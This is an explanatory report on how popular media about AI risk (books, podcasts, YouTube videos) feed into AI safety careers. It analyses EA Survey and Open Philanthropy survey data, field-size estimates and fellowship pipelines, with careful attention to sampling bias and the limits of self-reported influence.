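# Do Popular Books, Podcasts and Videos About AI Risk Bring People into AI Safety Work?

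## How someone goes from reading about AI risk to working on it

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Many of the people who do it trace their interest to a book, blog, podcast or YouTube video. Funders now spend millions of dollars on such media, partly in the hope of recruiting more people. But getting from a video to a job usually takes several years and involves a handful of organisations and many other influences, so anyone who wants to know what the video contributed has to start by understanding that path.

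People who warn of existential risk from AI think companies may soon build systems that outperform people at most work, and that humanity could lose control of these systems or a small group could use them to seize power. The result could be extinction, or what Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, calls "lock-in of a worse future". Experts disagree about how likely this is. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), by Zershaaneh Qureshi, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5% or more. It also cites the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who has called such worries "preposterous".

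AI safety jobs include more than research. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work internally, or look for ways to train them to behave as intended. Policy staff draft rules and advise governments. Communications staff write, campaign and make videos, and some of them first became interested in AI risk through similar videos. Operations staff handle hiring, budgets, events and payroll. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* also lists careers in computer security, AI hardware, grantmaking and capacity-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people in the field. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ some people to work on AI safety and others to work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), and some people drawn in by AI risk media end up doing capabilities work.

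### From first hearing to first job

The usual path has five stages: hearing the idea, taking it seriously, joining a group or course, doing a fellowship and getting a job.

For years, people were most likely to come across the idea on LessWrong, the web forum of the rationalist community (a loose network of people interested in reasoning well), where much early writing on AI risk appeared. Another likely place was 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that Todd co-founded. It offers advice through a website, podcast, videos, job board and calls, and has focused on advanced AI since 2025.

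Taking the idea seriously is the stage that leaves the fewest records. Somebody reads more, argues with friends, and at some point concludes that the problem is real and that they should do something about it. People can reach the first conclusion without the second, and effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good, has often led them from one to the other. EA is a main source of AI safety recruits. Its adherents tend to choose a problem before a career, looking for problems that are large, solvable and short of people. Some want to discuss the decision with an adviser, and 80,000 Hours reports about 1,400 advising calls a year in a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025.

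The next step is meeting other people interested in AI safety. Many universities have AI safety groups, and people without one nearby can take free introductory courses from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021. According to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people, though that total includes students on its biosecurity course.

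A fellowship is a short period of supervised work that gives a newcomer something to show an employer. The best known is MATS, a selective research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. According to *Applying to MATS*, a call for its summer 2026 cohort, the initial programme lasts twelve weeks, MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) compares MATS projects with those of SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp.

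A former fellow may then find a job in AI safety through a mentor or a listing such as the 80,000 Hours job board. Much of the money behind these stages comes from Coefficient Giving, the large funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact reported having raised $35 million from it, including $25 million in July 2025.

Many people skip stages. In *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp*, Katalina Hernandez (2026) describes a five-day residential course in England for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions. The organisers looked for people with little or no previous contact with AI safety events or effective altruism. Participants could use what they learned in the jobs they already had, so a count of people who changed employer would not include them.

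### How many people work in the field

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety workers. Stephen McAleese has published the best-documented estimates. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the total at about 400 full-time equivalents (two half-time jobs count as one), 300 of them in technical research. McAleese's 2025 update raised the total to 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work.

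For the update, McAleese listed about seventy technical organisations and somewhat fewer than fifty others, using an AI research tool to help find them. McAleese then looked at each organisation's staff page, staff LinkedIn profiles and publications, and settled on a number by what McAleese called an intuitive guess.

The guesses are too low in some places and too high in others. They leave out university researchers who work full-time on AI safety in departments that do not use the phrase, as well as organisations that McAleese did not come across, probably including Chinese institutes. The list also includes 25 full-time equivalents at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with broad interests in AI and society, but a member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of that work bore on the risks in question.

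That same centre shows why the rise from 400 to 1,100 is not a clean measure of growth. In the discussion under the 2022 estimate, the conservative figure for it was five. It did not necessarily hire twenty people in the meantime; its staff may have been counted more generously the second time. McAleese also acknowledges that the later list covers more organisations, some of which already existed at the time of the first. The update's year-by-year curves don't help, because they use each organisation's present headcount for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with thirty safety researchers in 2010. The field has certainly grown since 2022, but the two totals probably exaggerate the growth.

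Estimates of how many people work on AI safety depend on who is counted. Answering a question in 2022, Benjamin Hilton said that the count in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an 80,000 Hours profile, included only people working directly on AI safety. It left out Hilton's own time writing the profile, everyone else at 80,000 Hours, and people still learning the skills they would need. Operations staff were a borderline case. Under that definition, someone who starts a podcast about AI risk after being inspired by another one has not joined the field, but they would count under the wider definition used here, which includes support work.

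More recent figures are higher. Qureshi thinks 1,100 is an undercount because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, and 80,000 Hours now estimates "a few thousand". Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, said in an October 2026 BlueDot Impact podcast that two to three thousand people were "working full time on trying to make AI go well". Todd, replying to a reader, was confident that thousands rather than tens of thousands work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster, but these were unpublished. All three figures are impressions from well-placed people, and "trying to make AI go well" is a broader category than McAleese's. Still, two to three thousand is a reasonable working figure for late 2026.

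A few hundred recruits a year are a large addition to a field of that size. Three hundred newcomers would enlarge it by more than a quarter by McAleese's figures and by 10 to 15% by Erwan's. The same number would add less than 4% to the staff of the World Health Organization, which Qureshi uses for comparison and which employs over 8,000 people. A single programme can operate on this scale. MATS places about 120 fellows in each cohort and, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, is moving to three cohorts a year. That would make about 360 places a year, though some fellows would already be in the field. The companies and laboratories building AI draw on a far larger pool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million job postings for AI development in the United States between January 2010 and February 2026.

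Recruiting more people matters most if the field is short of them. Todd argues that an extra person does the most good on a problem that few others are working on, and Erwan regards talent as the bottleneck in AI safety. Hernandez disagrees. She writes that more people than ever want to do AI safety research, and that the bottleneck is now political will and market incentives. If she is right, the three-hundredth new researcher would help much less than the first new official or company lawyer who understands the subject. Beginners also need supervision, and experienced researchers who can give it are scarce.

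Because AI safety is a small field, a video could add noticeably to its workforce and still recruit too few of its viewers for a survey to pick up easily. In 2025, 80,000 Hours released a 34-minute video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The video had 5.1 million views when 80,000 Hours published its review. If fifty viewers eventually took jobs in AI safety because of it, they would make up 2% of a field of 2,500 people, but there would be only about one of them for every 100,000 views. A survey of ten thousand viewers would most likely include none of them.

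### Four questions about the same recruit

People who disagree about whether AI risk media "work" are often answering different questions. *First exposure* is where a person first heard of AI risk. *Influence* is whatever a person credits with changing their career, whether or not it came first. A *conversion rate* is the share of people at one stage, such as watching a video, who reach a later one, such as getting a job. The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the book, video or programme.

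First exposure, influence, conversion rate and counterfactual effect each require different evidence. Researchers can study the first two by asking people in the field, though the answers depend on memory. A conversion rate requires a count of the whole audience, and surveys of AI safety workers miss nearly all of it. The counterfactual effect is even harder to measure because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the podcast. Evaluators instead use comparison groups or ask people to guess. MATS used the second method in a 2025 survey of its alumni. It received 123 replies, mostly from engaged and successful alumni, and warns that their opinions of what the programme did for them are subjective and not a controlled estimate.

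Similar survey questions can get very different answers. In the 2024 EA Survey of people involved in effective altruism (EA), 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in EA. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% named 80,000 Hours, and personal connections were the most common answer. 80,000 Hours reports both percentages in its review. They cover people who joined EA in general, many of whom do not work on AI, and they don't measure what share of the organisation's readers ever joined anything.

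An invented example shows how far apart the four answers can be. In 2021, a friend sends Marta, a chemistry student, a YouTube video about AI taking over the world. She watches half of it and forgets it. Three years later, she listens to a podcast interview with a safety researcher, and within a week she changes her thesis topic. She then takes an online course, wins a fellowship, and in 2026 starts a job testing whether AI models can help people make toxins.

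Marta's first exposure was the video, but she would name the podcast as her influence. A conversion rate describes a whole audience. If 40,000 people heard the episode and ten of them, including Marta, now work in AI safety, the rate is one in 4,000. The podcast's counterfactual effect depends on what Marta would have done without it. If her flatmate was about to join the university's AI safety group and would have brought her along a year later, the podcast gained the field one year of her work rather than a career. Marta could not say whether the half-watched video did nothing or was the reason she pressed play on the train.

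The people who made the video and podcast and those who ran the course and fellowship can each truthfully list her among the people they reached who now work in AI safety, so adding up the four lists would count her four times.

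## Where people say they first heard of the ideas

First exposure is easy to ask about because most people can say in a word or two where they first heard of an idea. Surveyors have collected thousands of answers since 2014, but nearly all of them concern effective altruism (EA) rather than AI safety. Someone can belong to an EA group for years before taking any interest in AI, so the answers are only indirect evidence about what draws people into AI safety work.

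### The 2024 EA Survey

Most of the answers come from the EA Survey, an online questionnaire open to anyone involved in effective altruism (EA). In 2024, respondents could choose only one answer for where they had first heard of EA. The options included 80,000 Hours, podcasts, local groups, "Other" and "I don't remember". The most common answer was a personal contact (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and a book, article or blog post (12.7%). Another 8.4% chose Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex.

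Personal contacts come first partly because the list splits media into many small categories. Taken together, media introduced more of these people to EA than personal contacts did. 80,000 Hours, Astral Codex Ten and the general category for books, articles and blogs add up to 36.9%, about twice the share for personal contacts, even without podcasts, TED talks and LessWrong.

The survey also doesn't cleanly separate friends from websites, because someone whose friend sent them a link to 80,000 Hours could choose either as their answer. Some respondents who chose "personal contact" explained that the contact had sent them to 80,000 Hours or to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Moss's *EA Survey 2019* reports that, of 92 people who chose 80,000 Hours and described how they found it, about 17% had heard of it from someone they knew and 23% had been searching for something like "careers that do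 the most good".

The options have changed over the years, but the three leading answers in 2024 are roughly comparable with those in earlier surveys:

| First heard of EA from | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 14% | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 9.6% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | about 11% | 9% | 13.1% | 12.7% |

The share of people naming personal contacts peaked in *EA Survey 2022* and then fell, while the share naming 80,000 Hours has risen steadily from between 3% and 5% in 2014 and 2015. The largest change is in LessWrong, which was the most common answer in 2014, at 39.1%, and is now in single figures. Its share would have shrunk even if it had kept introducing the same number of people to EA each year, because other sources grew along with EA. The decline is therefore weak evidence that LessWrong introduces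 fewer people to EA. It is even weaker evidence about AI safety, since someone who reads about AI risk on LessWrong today may already have known about EA, or may never get involved in it.

Each survey includes both long-standing members and newcomers, so recent changes are easier to see among people who have just joined. In the newest group in the 2024 survey, 24.6% had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours. The share who first heard of it on a podcast peaked in 2020. According to *EA Survey 2020* by Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the survey, 15.2% of people who got involved that year had first heard of EA on a podcast, and 59% of the podcast answers with details referred to Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author with a large general audience. That year Harris interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and publicly took a pledge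 to give to charity. Podcasts were a less common answer among people who joined after 2022. One sympathetic host can apparently bring in a noticeable share of a year's recruits, but the effect may not last.

### The books and podcasts they name

In 2024, 111 people said that a book had introduced them to EA. They most often named MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (29.7% of mentions), followed by two books by the philosopher Peter Singer, *The Life You Can Save* (20.7%) and *The Most Good You Can Do* (9%). Among the 136 people who had first heard of EA on a podcast, 50.7% named Harris's *Making Sense*. *The Tim Ferriss Show* was second at 8.8%.

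Those percentages represent about 69 people for *Making Sense* and 33 for *Doing Good Better*. The true gap may be smaller, because some respondents who chose the reading category never gave a title, but one general-interest podcast seems to have introduced more of the sample to EA than any single book did. Hardly any of this media is about AI risk. *Doing Good Better* and Singer's two books are mostly about charity and global poverty. If they brought readers into AI safety, they did so through EA, and those readers learned the arguments about AI elsewhere.

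*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a long piece of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was among the first to write at length about the danger of AI. In 2024 it accounted for only 4.5% of book mentions, from about five people. But many of its readers went on to LessWrong and gave LessWrong as their answer. Moss found in 2019 that 24% of the written comments from people who had chosen LessWrong mentioned HPMOR.

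LessWrong's 2023 census, which 558 people took, shows how much the EA Survey's categories hide. The most common way respondents had found the site was HPMOR, Yudkowsky's novel, which few people report as a route into EA. It was named by 149 people (28.5%), well ahead of links from Scott Alexander's blog (16.3%) and friends (11.1%). It also came first, at 21.5%, among people who had been in the community for five years or less, so the result does not depend on fans who found the novel while Yudkowsky was still writing it. The census can't show how many of these readers went on to AI safety jobs. About 16% of respondents worked or studied in AI, but the question did not separate safety from capabilities.

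Mentions of the 80,000 Hours podcast are also hard to count, because its listeners could choose either "podcast" or "80,000 Hours". Moss found few mentions of it under either answer in 2019, and suggested that it matters more to people who already know about EA. If so, the podcast would be a poor way of introducing people to EA but possibly a good way of influencing them later.

Few respondents mentioned YouTube. In 2020, 17 people who had answered "Other" mentioned it, and nine of them had been watching two French channels, Mr. Phi and Science4All. In 2024, videos other than TED talks accounted for 2% of men's answers and 0.4% of women's. Both surveys are too early to show what the recent spending on video has achieved. 80,000 Hours released its film about *AI 2027* a year after the 2024 survey, and viewers usually take more than a year to become involved enough in effective altruism to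 answer a survey about it.

### How much of it was outreach

People who say they first heard of EA from an article may have clicked on an advertisement or read a hostile newspaper story. For the 2024 survey, the analysts therefore read 1,196 written answers and judged whether anyone in EA had been trying to reach each respondent.

Of the respondents, 31.2% first heard about EA through *active outreach*, meaning deliberate promotion such as advertisements, EA groups, and talks or podcast appearances by prominent people in the movement. Another 24% came through *passive outreach*, meaning they found something that members of the movement had made but nobody was promoting to them at the time. The remaining 44.8% heard about EA in other ways, such as from a friend or from a journalist with no connection to the movement.

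Under this scheme, MacAskill's interview with Harris counts as active outreach, and coming across *Doing Good Better* in a library counts as passive. The analysts admit the boundary is partly subjective. A reader may find a book by chance only because a publicist worked to get it into shops.

The figures don't show that outreach produced 55% of EA's recruits and the other 45% came by themselves. A friend who brought up EA may have learned about it from an advertisement, and someone who clicked on an advertisement might otherwise have heard about EA from a friend a month later. The split between active and passive is more useful. About half of the people who came through 80,000 Hours did so passively, often because they were already looking for an ethical career. The same website could work much less well for people who aren't looking for one.

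### How the sample shapes the answer

Nobody has a list of everyone in effective altruism, so the EA Survey's organisers cannot draw a random sample. They send out emails and ask websites, newsletters and blogs to share a link. This biases the results. If 80,000 Hours advertises the survey to its readers, more of them will take part, and more respondents will say they first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours.

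The organisers can check how much this matters because they tag the survey link differently for each place that shares it. The link in Rethink Priorities' invitation to LessWrong users, *Vaguely interested in Effective Altruism?* (2022), for instance, ended in a code for LessWrong. In 2024, 29.4% of respondents reached the survey through direct emails, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten. When the analysts left out everyone who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and 80,000 Hours dropped from second place to third.

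For the overall figure to be 15.8%, roughly 35% of the people who arrived through the 80,000 Hours link must have first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours, about three times the rate among everyone else. The same calculation for Astral Codex Ten gives about 31% of those who came from the blog first hearing of EA there, compared with 4.6% of the rest.

Excluding respondents who found the survey through the 80,000 Hours newsletter overcorrects, because it also removes genuine recruits. People who discovered EA through 80,000 Hours are more likely to subscribe to its newsletter and so to see the survey there. Rethink Priorities called the same exercise an extreme over-correction in 2020, when it lowered the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours from 12.8% to around 8%. Considering only this source of bias, the true share for 2024 is probably between 11.5% and 15.8%.

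Some of the trends are less certain than the rankings. Astral Codex Ten's share appeared to nearly double, from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024, but the 2024 figure falls to 4.6% without the respondents who reached the survey through the blog. Much of the rise could mean only that more of its readers clicked on the survey link, though a fair comparison would need the same adjustment for 2022.

The check also doesn't account for people who never saw a link or had lost interest by the time they did. The survey gives good data on active members, as Jamie Harris (2023) notes in *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, but data on people who are still exploring is harder to get. If a podcast introduced a hundred thousand listeners to EA and nearly all of them forgot about it, those who forgot would not be in the sample.

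### Open Philanthropy's chosen respondents

Most people who fill in the EA Survey don't work on AI safety. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed a smaller group who were more likely to do so. It asked its advisers to suggest people who had come to their attention since 2017 and who were doing, or might do, longtermist priority work, meaning work on whatever matters most for the long-run future. Preventing an AI catastrophe is a large part of that work. The results on where people first heard of the ideas cover 217 people.

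The question was also broader. Respondents described in their own words how they first came across EA or "EA-adjacent" ideas, the latter mostly meaning rationality and Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk. Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. Someone who first came across these ideas in that book would count here even if they had never heard of effective altruism at the time.

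Open Philanthropy then tagged each story with up to three sources, though most got only one. Someone the respondent knew was involved in some way in 36% of the stories (79 of 217). The tag for personal contacts applied to roughly 26%, because it required that person to be central to the story. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR, and the respondent loved it and then spent hours on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy credited HPMOR.

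The personal contacts were a large number of ordinary friends, partners and relatives, and no individual introduced more than two of the 217.

About 2% of the group, four or five people, had come through podcasts, compared with around 7% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey. Timing is enough to explain most of the gap. Half of the group had first come across the ideas in 2015 or earlier, before 80,000 Hours launched its podcast and before Harris's 2020 interview with MacAskill. Among EA Survey respondents who got involved before 2017, only 3% had come through podcasts. The 2% is therefore weak evidence about whether podcasts now attract mostly casual followers or also reach people who go on to important work.

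The rest of the ranking was much like the EA Survey's. Personal contacts came first in both, by a wider margin among the chosen respondents, who were also somewhat more likely to name LessWrong and HPMOR. About 4% of the chosen respondents first heard of the ideas in a school or university class, usually in philosophy, which put classes ahead of both Slate Star Codex and Bostrom's writing. With 217 respondents, though, a gap of a few percentage points is only a handful of people.

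The median respondent first heard of the ideas at 20, and 27% were 18 or younger. In the *EA Survey 2022*, the median age at first getting involved in EA was 24. These figures measure different events, hearing about an idea and getting involved in a movement, so they do not show that future AI safety workers start younger. Open Philanthropy estimated that an adviser typically noticed its respondents two to four years after they first heard the ideas. A survey of such people will therefore always be some years out of date about which media introduce people to the ideas.

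Together, the two samples suggest that friends matter somewhat more among people who become deeply involved. In the 2024 EA Survey, too, personal contacts had introduced more of the highly engaged respondents (19.9%) than of the others (15.6%), while 80,000 Hours had introduced fewer of the highly engaged (13.9%) than of the others (18.2%). The difference could be because friends are better recruiters, because they choose whom to tell, or because newcomers are usually less engaged and more of them come from 80,000 Hours. In Moss's regression on the 2019 data, where people had first heard of EA did not significantly predict how engaged they were.

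### Hearing of EA is not hearing of AI risk

Even a perfect EA Survey wouldn't settle the main question, because it asks where people first heard of effective altruism rather than AI risk. Earlier analyses of its data found that about 60% of longtermists had previously prioritized another cause. Many of them presumably heard about effective altruism in connection with global poverty or animal welfare and became interested in AI later. They might answer the survey with a Singer TED talk even if they first learned about AI risk from a LessWrong post or a conversation at a university group.

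About 6% of Open Philanthropy's respondents mentioned finding two sets of ideas independently, often rationality and EA, and only later learning that they were connected. They mentioned this without being asked, so the true share is probably higher.

The importance of 80,000 Hours is the result most likely to mislead, because until 2025 it gave advice on many causes. A person who first heard of effective altruism (EA) from it before then may have been reading about malaria or factory farming. People who come to AI safety through a machine learning degree or a government job, with no interest in EA, also have no reason to take the EA Survey.

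### Asking people in AI safety

The obvious way to find out is to ask people who work on AI safety where they first heard of AI risk. Several organisations have surveyed people in or near the field, but most of them were studying other questions.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but it doesn't report how they first heard of AI risk. It does report how long they had been involved, along with their personalities, moral values, politics and opinions of the field. The respondents included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller groups, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio recruited virtually all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so any answers about first exposure would probably have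 overrepresented those two sites.

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, ran a broad survey asking people what information they lacked, what would help them and why they were not working on AI safety. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares the answers from industry and academia. People in industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships, while academics wanted reading lists and project ideas.

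The survey's organiser wrote in the comments that most respondents were strangers to AI Safety Support, because the group had spread the survey as widely as it could. She was correcting the analysis, which had first described the respondents as people the group had already worked with. She guessed from the timing of the responses that half had come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, but she had no tagged links to check this.

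If she had asked people where they first heard of AI risk, YouTube would very likely have appeared to be the main route into AI safety. AE Studio would very likely have got LessWrong as the main answer if it had asked the same question there. Both results would mostly have reflected where the surveyors posted their links. In the EA Survey, respondents recruited through one channel changed that channel's score by four percentage points even though they were less than a fifth of the sample, and Miles's audience may have been half of hers.

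Apart Research, which runs AI safety research projects, did ask how people first came across AI safety, in a survey aimed at the effective altruism and rationality communities. It wanted to compare the answers with people's first impressions, the arguments they now found convincing and their current views. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* gave an expected total of around 100 responses, from the EA Forum, a Facebook discussion group and similar places. The organisers planned to publish the results, but no write-up seems to have followed. A commenter on the AI Safety Support analysis later offered to privately share a survey of 70 people about what had converted them, which may have been the same one.

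One reader opened the form for *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, became frustrated and closed it, partly because of the question about first exposure. "I have no clue when I first heard about AI safety," the reader wrote, explaining that the idea had arrived gradually. Long-standing LessWrong users may often have the same difficulty, as may people who grew up with films about murderous robots and can't say when they began to see the subject as more than fiction. People who can name a first source may be disproportionately those who met the idea suddenly, in a book or a video, which would make media look more important than it is.

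Fellowship applications avoid some of these problems because the programme sees everyone who applies, not just those who answer surveys. One of MATS's directors listed the main sources of applicants for one round, with personal recommendations first, followed by posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and AI safety student groups. The list gives no percentages, and it covers how people came to apply to MATS rather than where they first heard of the ideas. Someone who saw the call on X had probably been following AI safety accounts already.

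Anyone repeating the EA Survey's question now would need a longer list of answers. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* includes the YouTube channels AI in Context and Rational Animations, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Reddit and LinkedIn among its first sources, but gives no figures for how many people each one reaches.

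## What people credit with changing their careers

People often hear of an idea from one source and change their career because of another. Few people say they first heard of effective altruism (EA) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Yet Rethink Priorities reports that in the 2020 EA Survey, 20.6% of respondents chose the podcast as one of the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, compared with 21.5% for all EA books combined.

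The popular blog Wait But Why may have been better at introducing people to the ideas than at influencing their careers. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, about half as many respondents were introduced to the ideas by its posts on superintelligence and on careers as by Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. But only a few respondents said the blog had been important to what they went on to do. The numbers are too small to prove much, but one plausible reason for the difference is that the careers post links to 80,000 Hours, and readers who followed the link may have credited 80,000 Hours instead.

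Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) gives a similar example. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, read Yudkowsky's novel HPMOR and LessWrong in high school. During his physics PhD, he helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland. When Bergal asked him what had mattered most, he put that group first, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* second, a workshop in Berkeley third and HPMOR fourth.

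### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

The most detailed evidence on influence comes from the same 217 people whom Open Philanthropy asked about first exposure. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got replies from about 90%. It told them to expect two hours of questions, but a typical respondent probably took closer to three.

So few people declined that non-response can't have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem, because some of the advisers who suggested people worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, reports in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) that some respondents were heading for AI research or AI policy and others for movement-building or more general research, while many had no clear direction yet. About 44% of all respondents had taken their first degree at one of the world's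 top fifteen universities, compared with roughly 15% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey.

Respondents began the questionnaire with a long brainstorm, listing anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds. They then chose the four most important things. Open Philanthropy used these answers to measure how many people mentioned a source at all and how often it made someone's top four.

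Respondents then saw a list of 34 organisations, written works, and groups or forums connected with EA, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave an item one point for each respondent it had helped slightly, three for each it had helped and ten for each it had helped a lot, and subtracted points on the same scale for hindrance. Finally, respondents named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

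All four measures cover influences on a person's impact, which include more than what persuaded them to enter the field. OpenAI, for example, scored well when Open Philanthropy gave extra weight to respondents whose careers it considered most valuable, largely because OpenAI's employees rated their employer highly. An employer can score highly by giving someone a useful job, even if that person was already convinced that AI is dangerous.

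### Why the share for books changes

Among the 34 listed items, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, content such as books and blogs 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. When Rose included direct conversations with particular people, organisations received roughly 40%, individuals 30%, content 15%, and groups and forums 10%.

Content's share is much lower in the second comparison mostly because individuals take 30% and the shares have to add up to about 100%. Without individuals, the remaining 40%, 15% and 10% become about 62%, 23% and 15%, all within the ranges for the original list. Credit for conversations reduced the shares of organisations, groups and books by much the same proportion.

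The lower figure is also less certain because the comparison with individuals uses only the top-four answers, while the ranges for the listed items draw on several measures. Open Philanthropy had no list of individuals for respondents to rate, so it couldn't check the result another way.

Content's share falls again if every answer is counted. Respondents gave 867 top-four answers, and only about 38% fitted any of these categories. The rest included "supportive family", "medical school" and "inherent altruism". Content received about 15% of that 38%, or roughly 6% of all answers. Depending on which answers are counted, the same survey can therefore support a claim that EA-related writing accounts for a quarter, a seventh or a seventeenth of what shaped these people.

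None of these figures covers all media. The list classed 80,000 Hours as an organisation, so someone who changed careers after reading articles on its website added to the total for organisations. The list also separated LessWrong from Yudkowsky's writing, much of which he had published there. A count of everything people had read, watched or listened to would give media a larger share.

The 2020 EA Survey suggests that the conversations were useful partly for meeting people. Rethink Priorities asked what had most helped respondents change their minds or learn something important about their path to impact in the previous year. 80,000 Hours came first by a large margin, followed by personal contacts and books. But when asked what had helped them make a valuable new connection, respondents chose personal contacts and EA groups far more often than other sources.

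### Which writers ranked with organisations

The works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer scored well on most of Open Philanthropy's measures. The other sources that did were 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the main EA conferences, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. LessWrong did as well on some measures but worse on others.

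These rankings aren't adjusted for cost or size. One person's books and essays matched the work of organisations with many staff, which suggests that successful writing can be very cheap for what it achieves. But the next book may not do as well. Singer had been publishing for decades before EA existed, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the first to write seriously about the dangers of AI.

The best-scoring of the 34 items on Open Philanthropy's list earned about forty times as many points as the worst, and none earned more than 10% of the total. Open Philanthropy had thought that a few efforts might be more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. But it chose the items because it expected them to matter, so it left out the thousands of blogs and videos that influenced nobody. Bergal writes that the most successful content has been extremely influential, but that most people who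 produce content shouldn't expect to reach many others. In her experience, courses and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good.

Some of the influential material also put people off. Rose found that sources associated with the rationalist community drew negative reactions more often than other sources, even when their overall effect was strongly positive. People who were put off completely were unlikely to be invited to take the survey.

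### How the question changes the answer

Respondents gave different answers depending on whether they had seen the list. Local and university groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people answered from memory, but fourth or seventh on the measures based on the list. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th without the list to first or second with it. It advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking, since respondents knew it was running the survey and may have been crediting it for funding other items on the list.

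Open Philanthropy checked 50 sets of answers for contradictions. About 20% of those respondents put an organisation, work or group in their top four, but later ranked a different one above it when choosing from the list. The list may have reminded them of something they had forgotten, or led them to answer an easier question, such as whether they liked the organisation. Open Philanthropy couldn't tell which of its four measures was most accurate and recommended giving them about equal weight.

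Every measure relies on people's memories, which can be inaccurate. Open Philanthropy noted, in discussing a different survey question about the best age to discover these ideas, that respondents might want to present themselves as having always been sympathetic. They might also remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their current ones than they were. These biases could easily lead someone to give a respected book like *Superintelligence* too much credit and forget the video that made them want to read it.

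### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and Bergal, who works on its capacity-building team, published some of the results three years later. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at AI safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. They listed the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list of options. The answers included:

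| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

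University groups seem far ahead of any author partly because the table counts all the groups together but lists each author separately. The six authors in the table received 101 mentions in total, and Cold Takes, a blog by Holden Karnofsky, received another five. Some respondents probably named two authors, so between 37 and 106 respondents, or 11% to 32% of the sample, named at least one of the seven. Writing as a whole may therefore have been about as common an answer as university groups.

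The table's percentages aren't comparable with the shares of credit from 2020. In 2023, Bergal counted the people who named each influence, and each person could name four, so the percentages can add up to far more than 100%. For example, she reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. If every respondent gave four answers, and those 60% each named only one programme or organisation her team funded, such answers would make up 15% of the total.

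Bergal's team was partly assessing its own grants. It found some respondents through organisations that do capacity-building, and Bergal acknowledges that people may have been thinking of programmes her team funded because her team was asking. She says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published table does not include those corrections. She also uses the results to argue that more people should take up capacity-building, the work her team funds. The 60% is good evidence that many respondents valued programmes the team supported, but much weaker evidence that respondents would be doing something else without those programmes.

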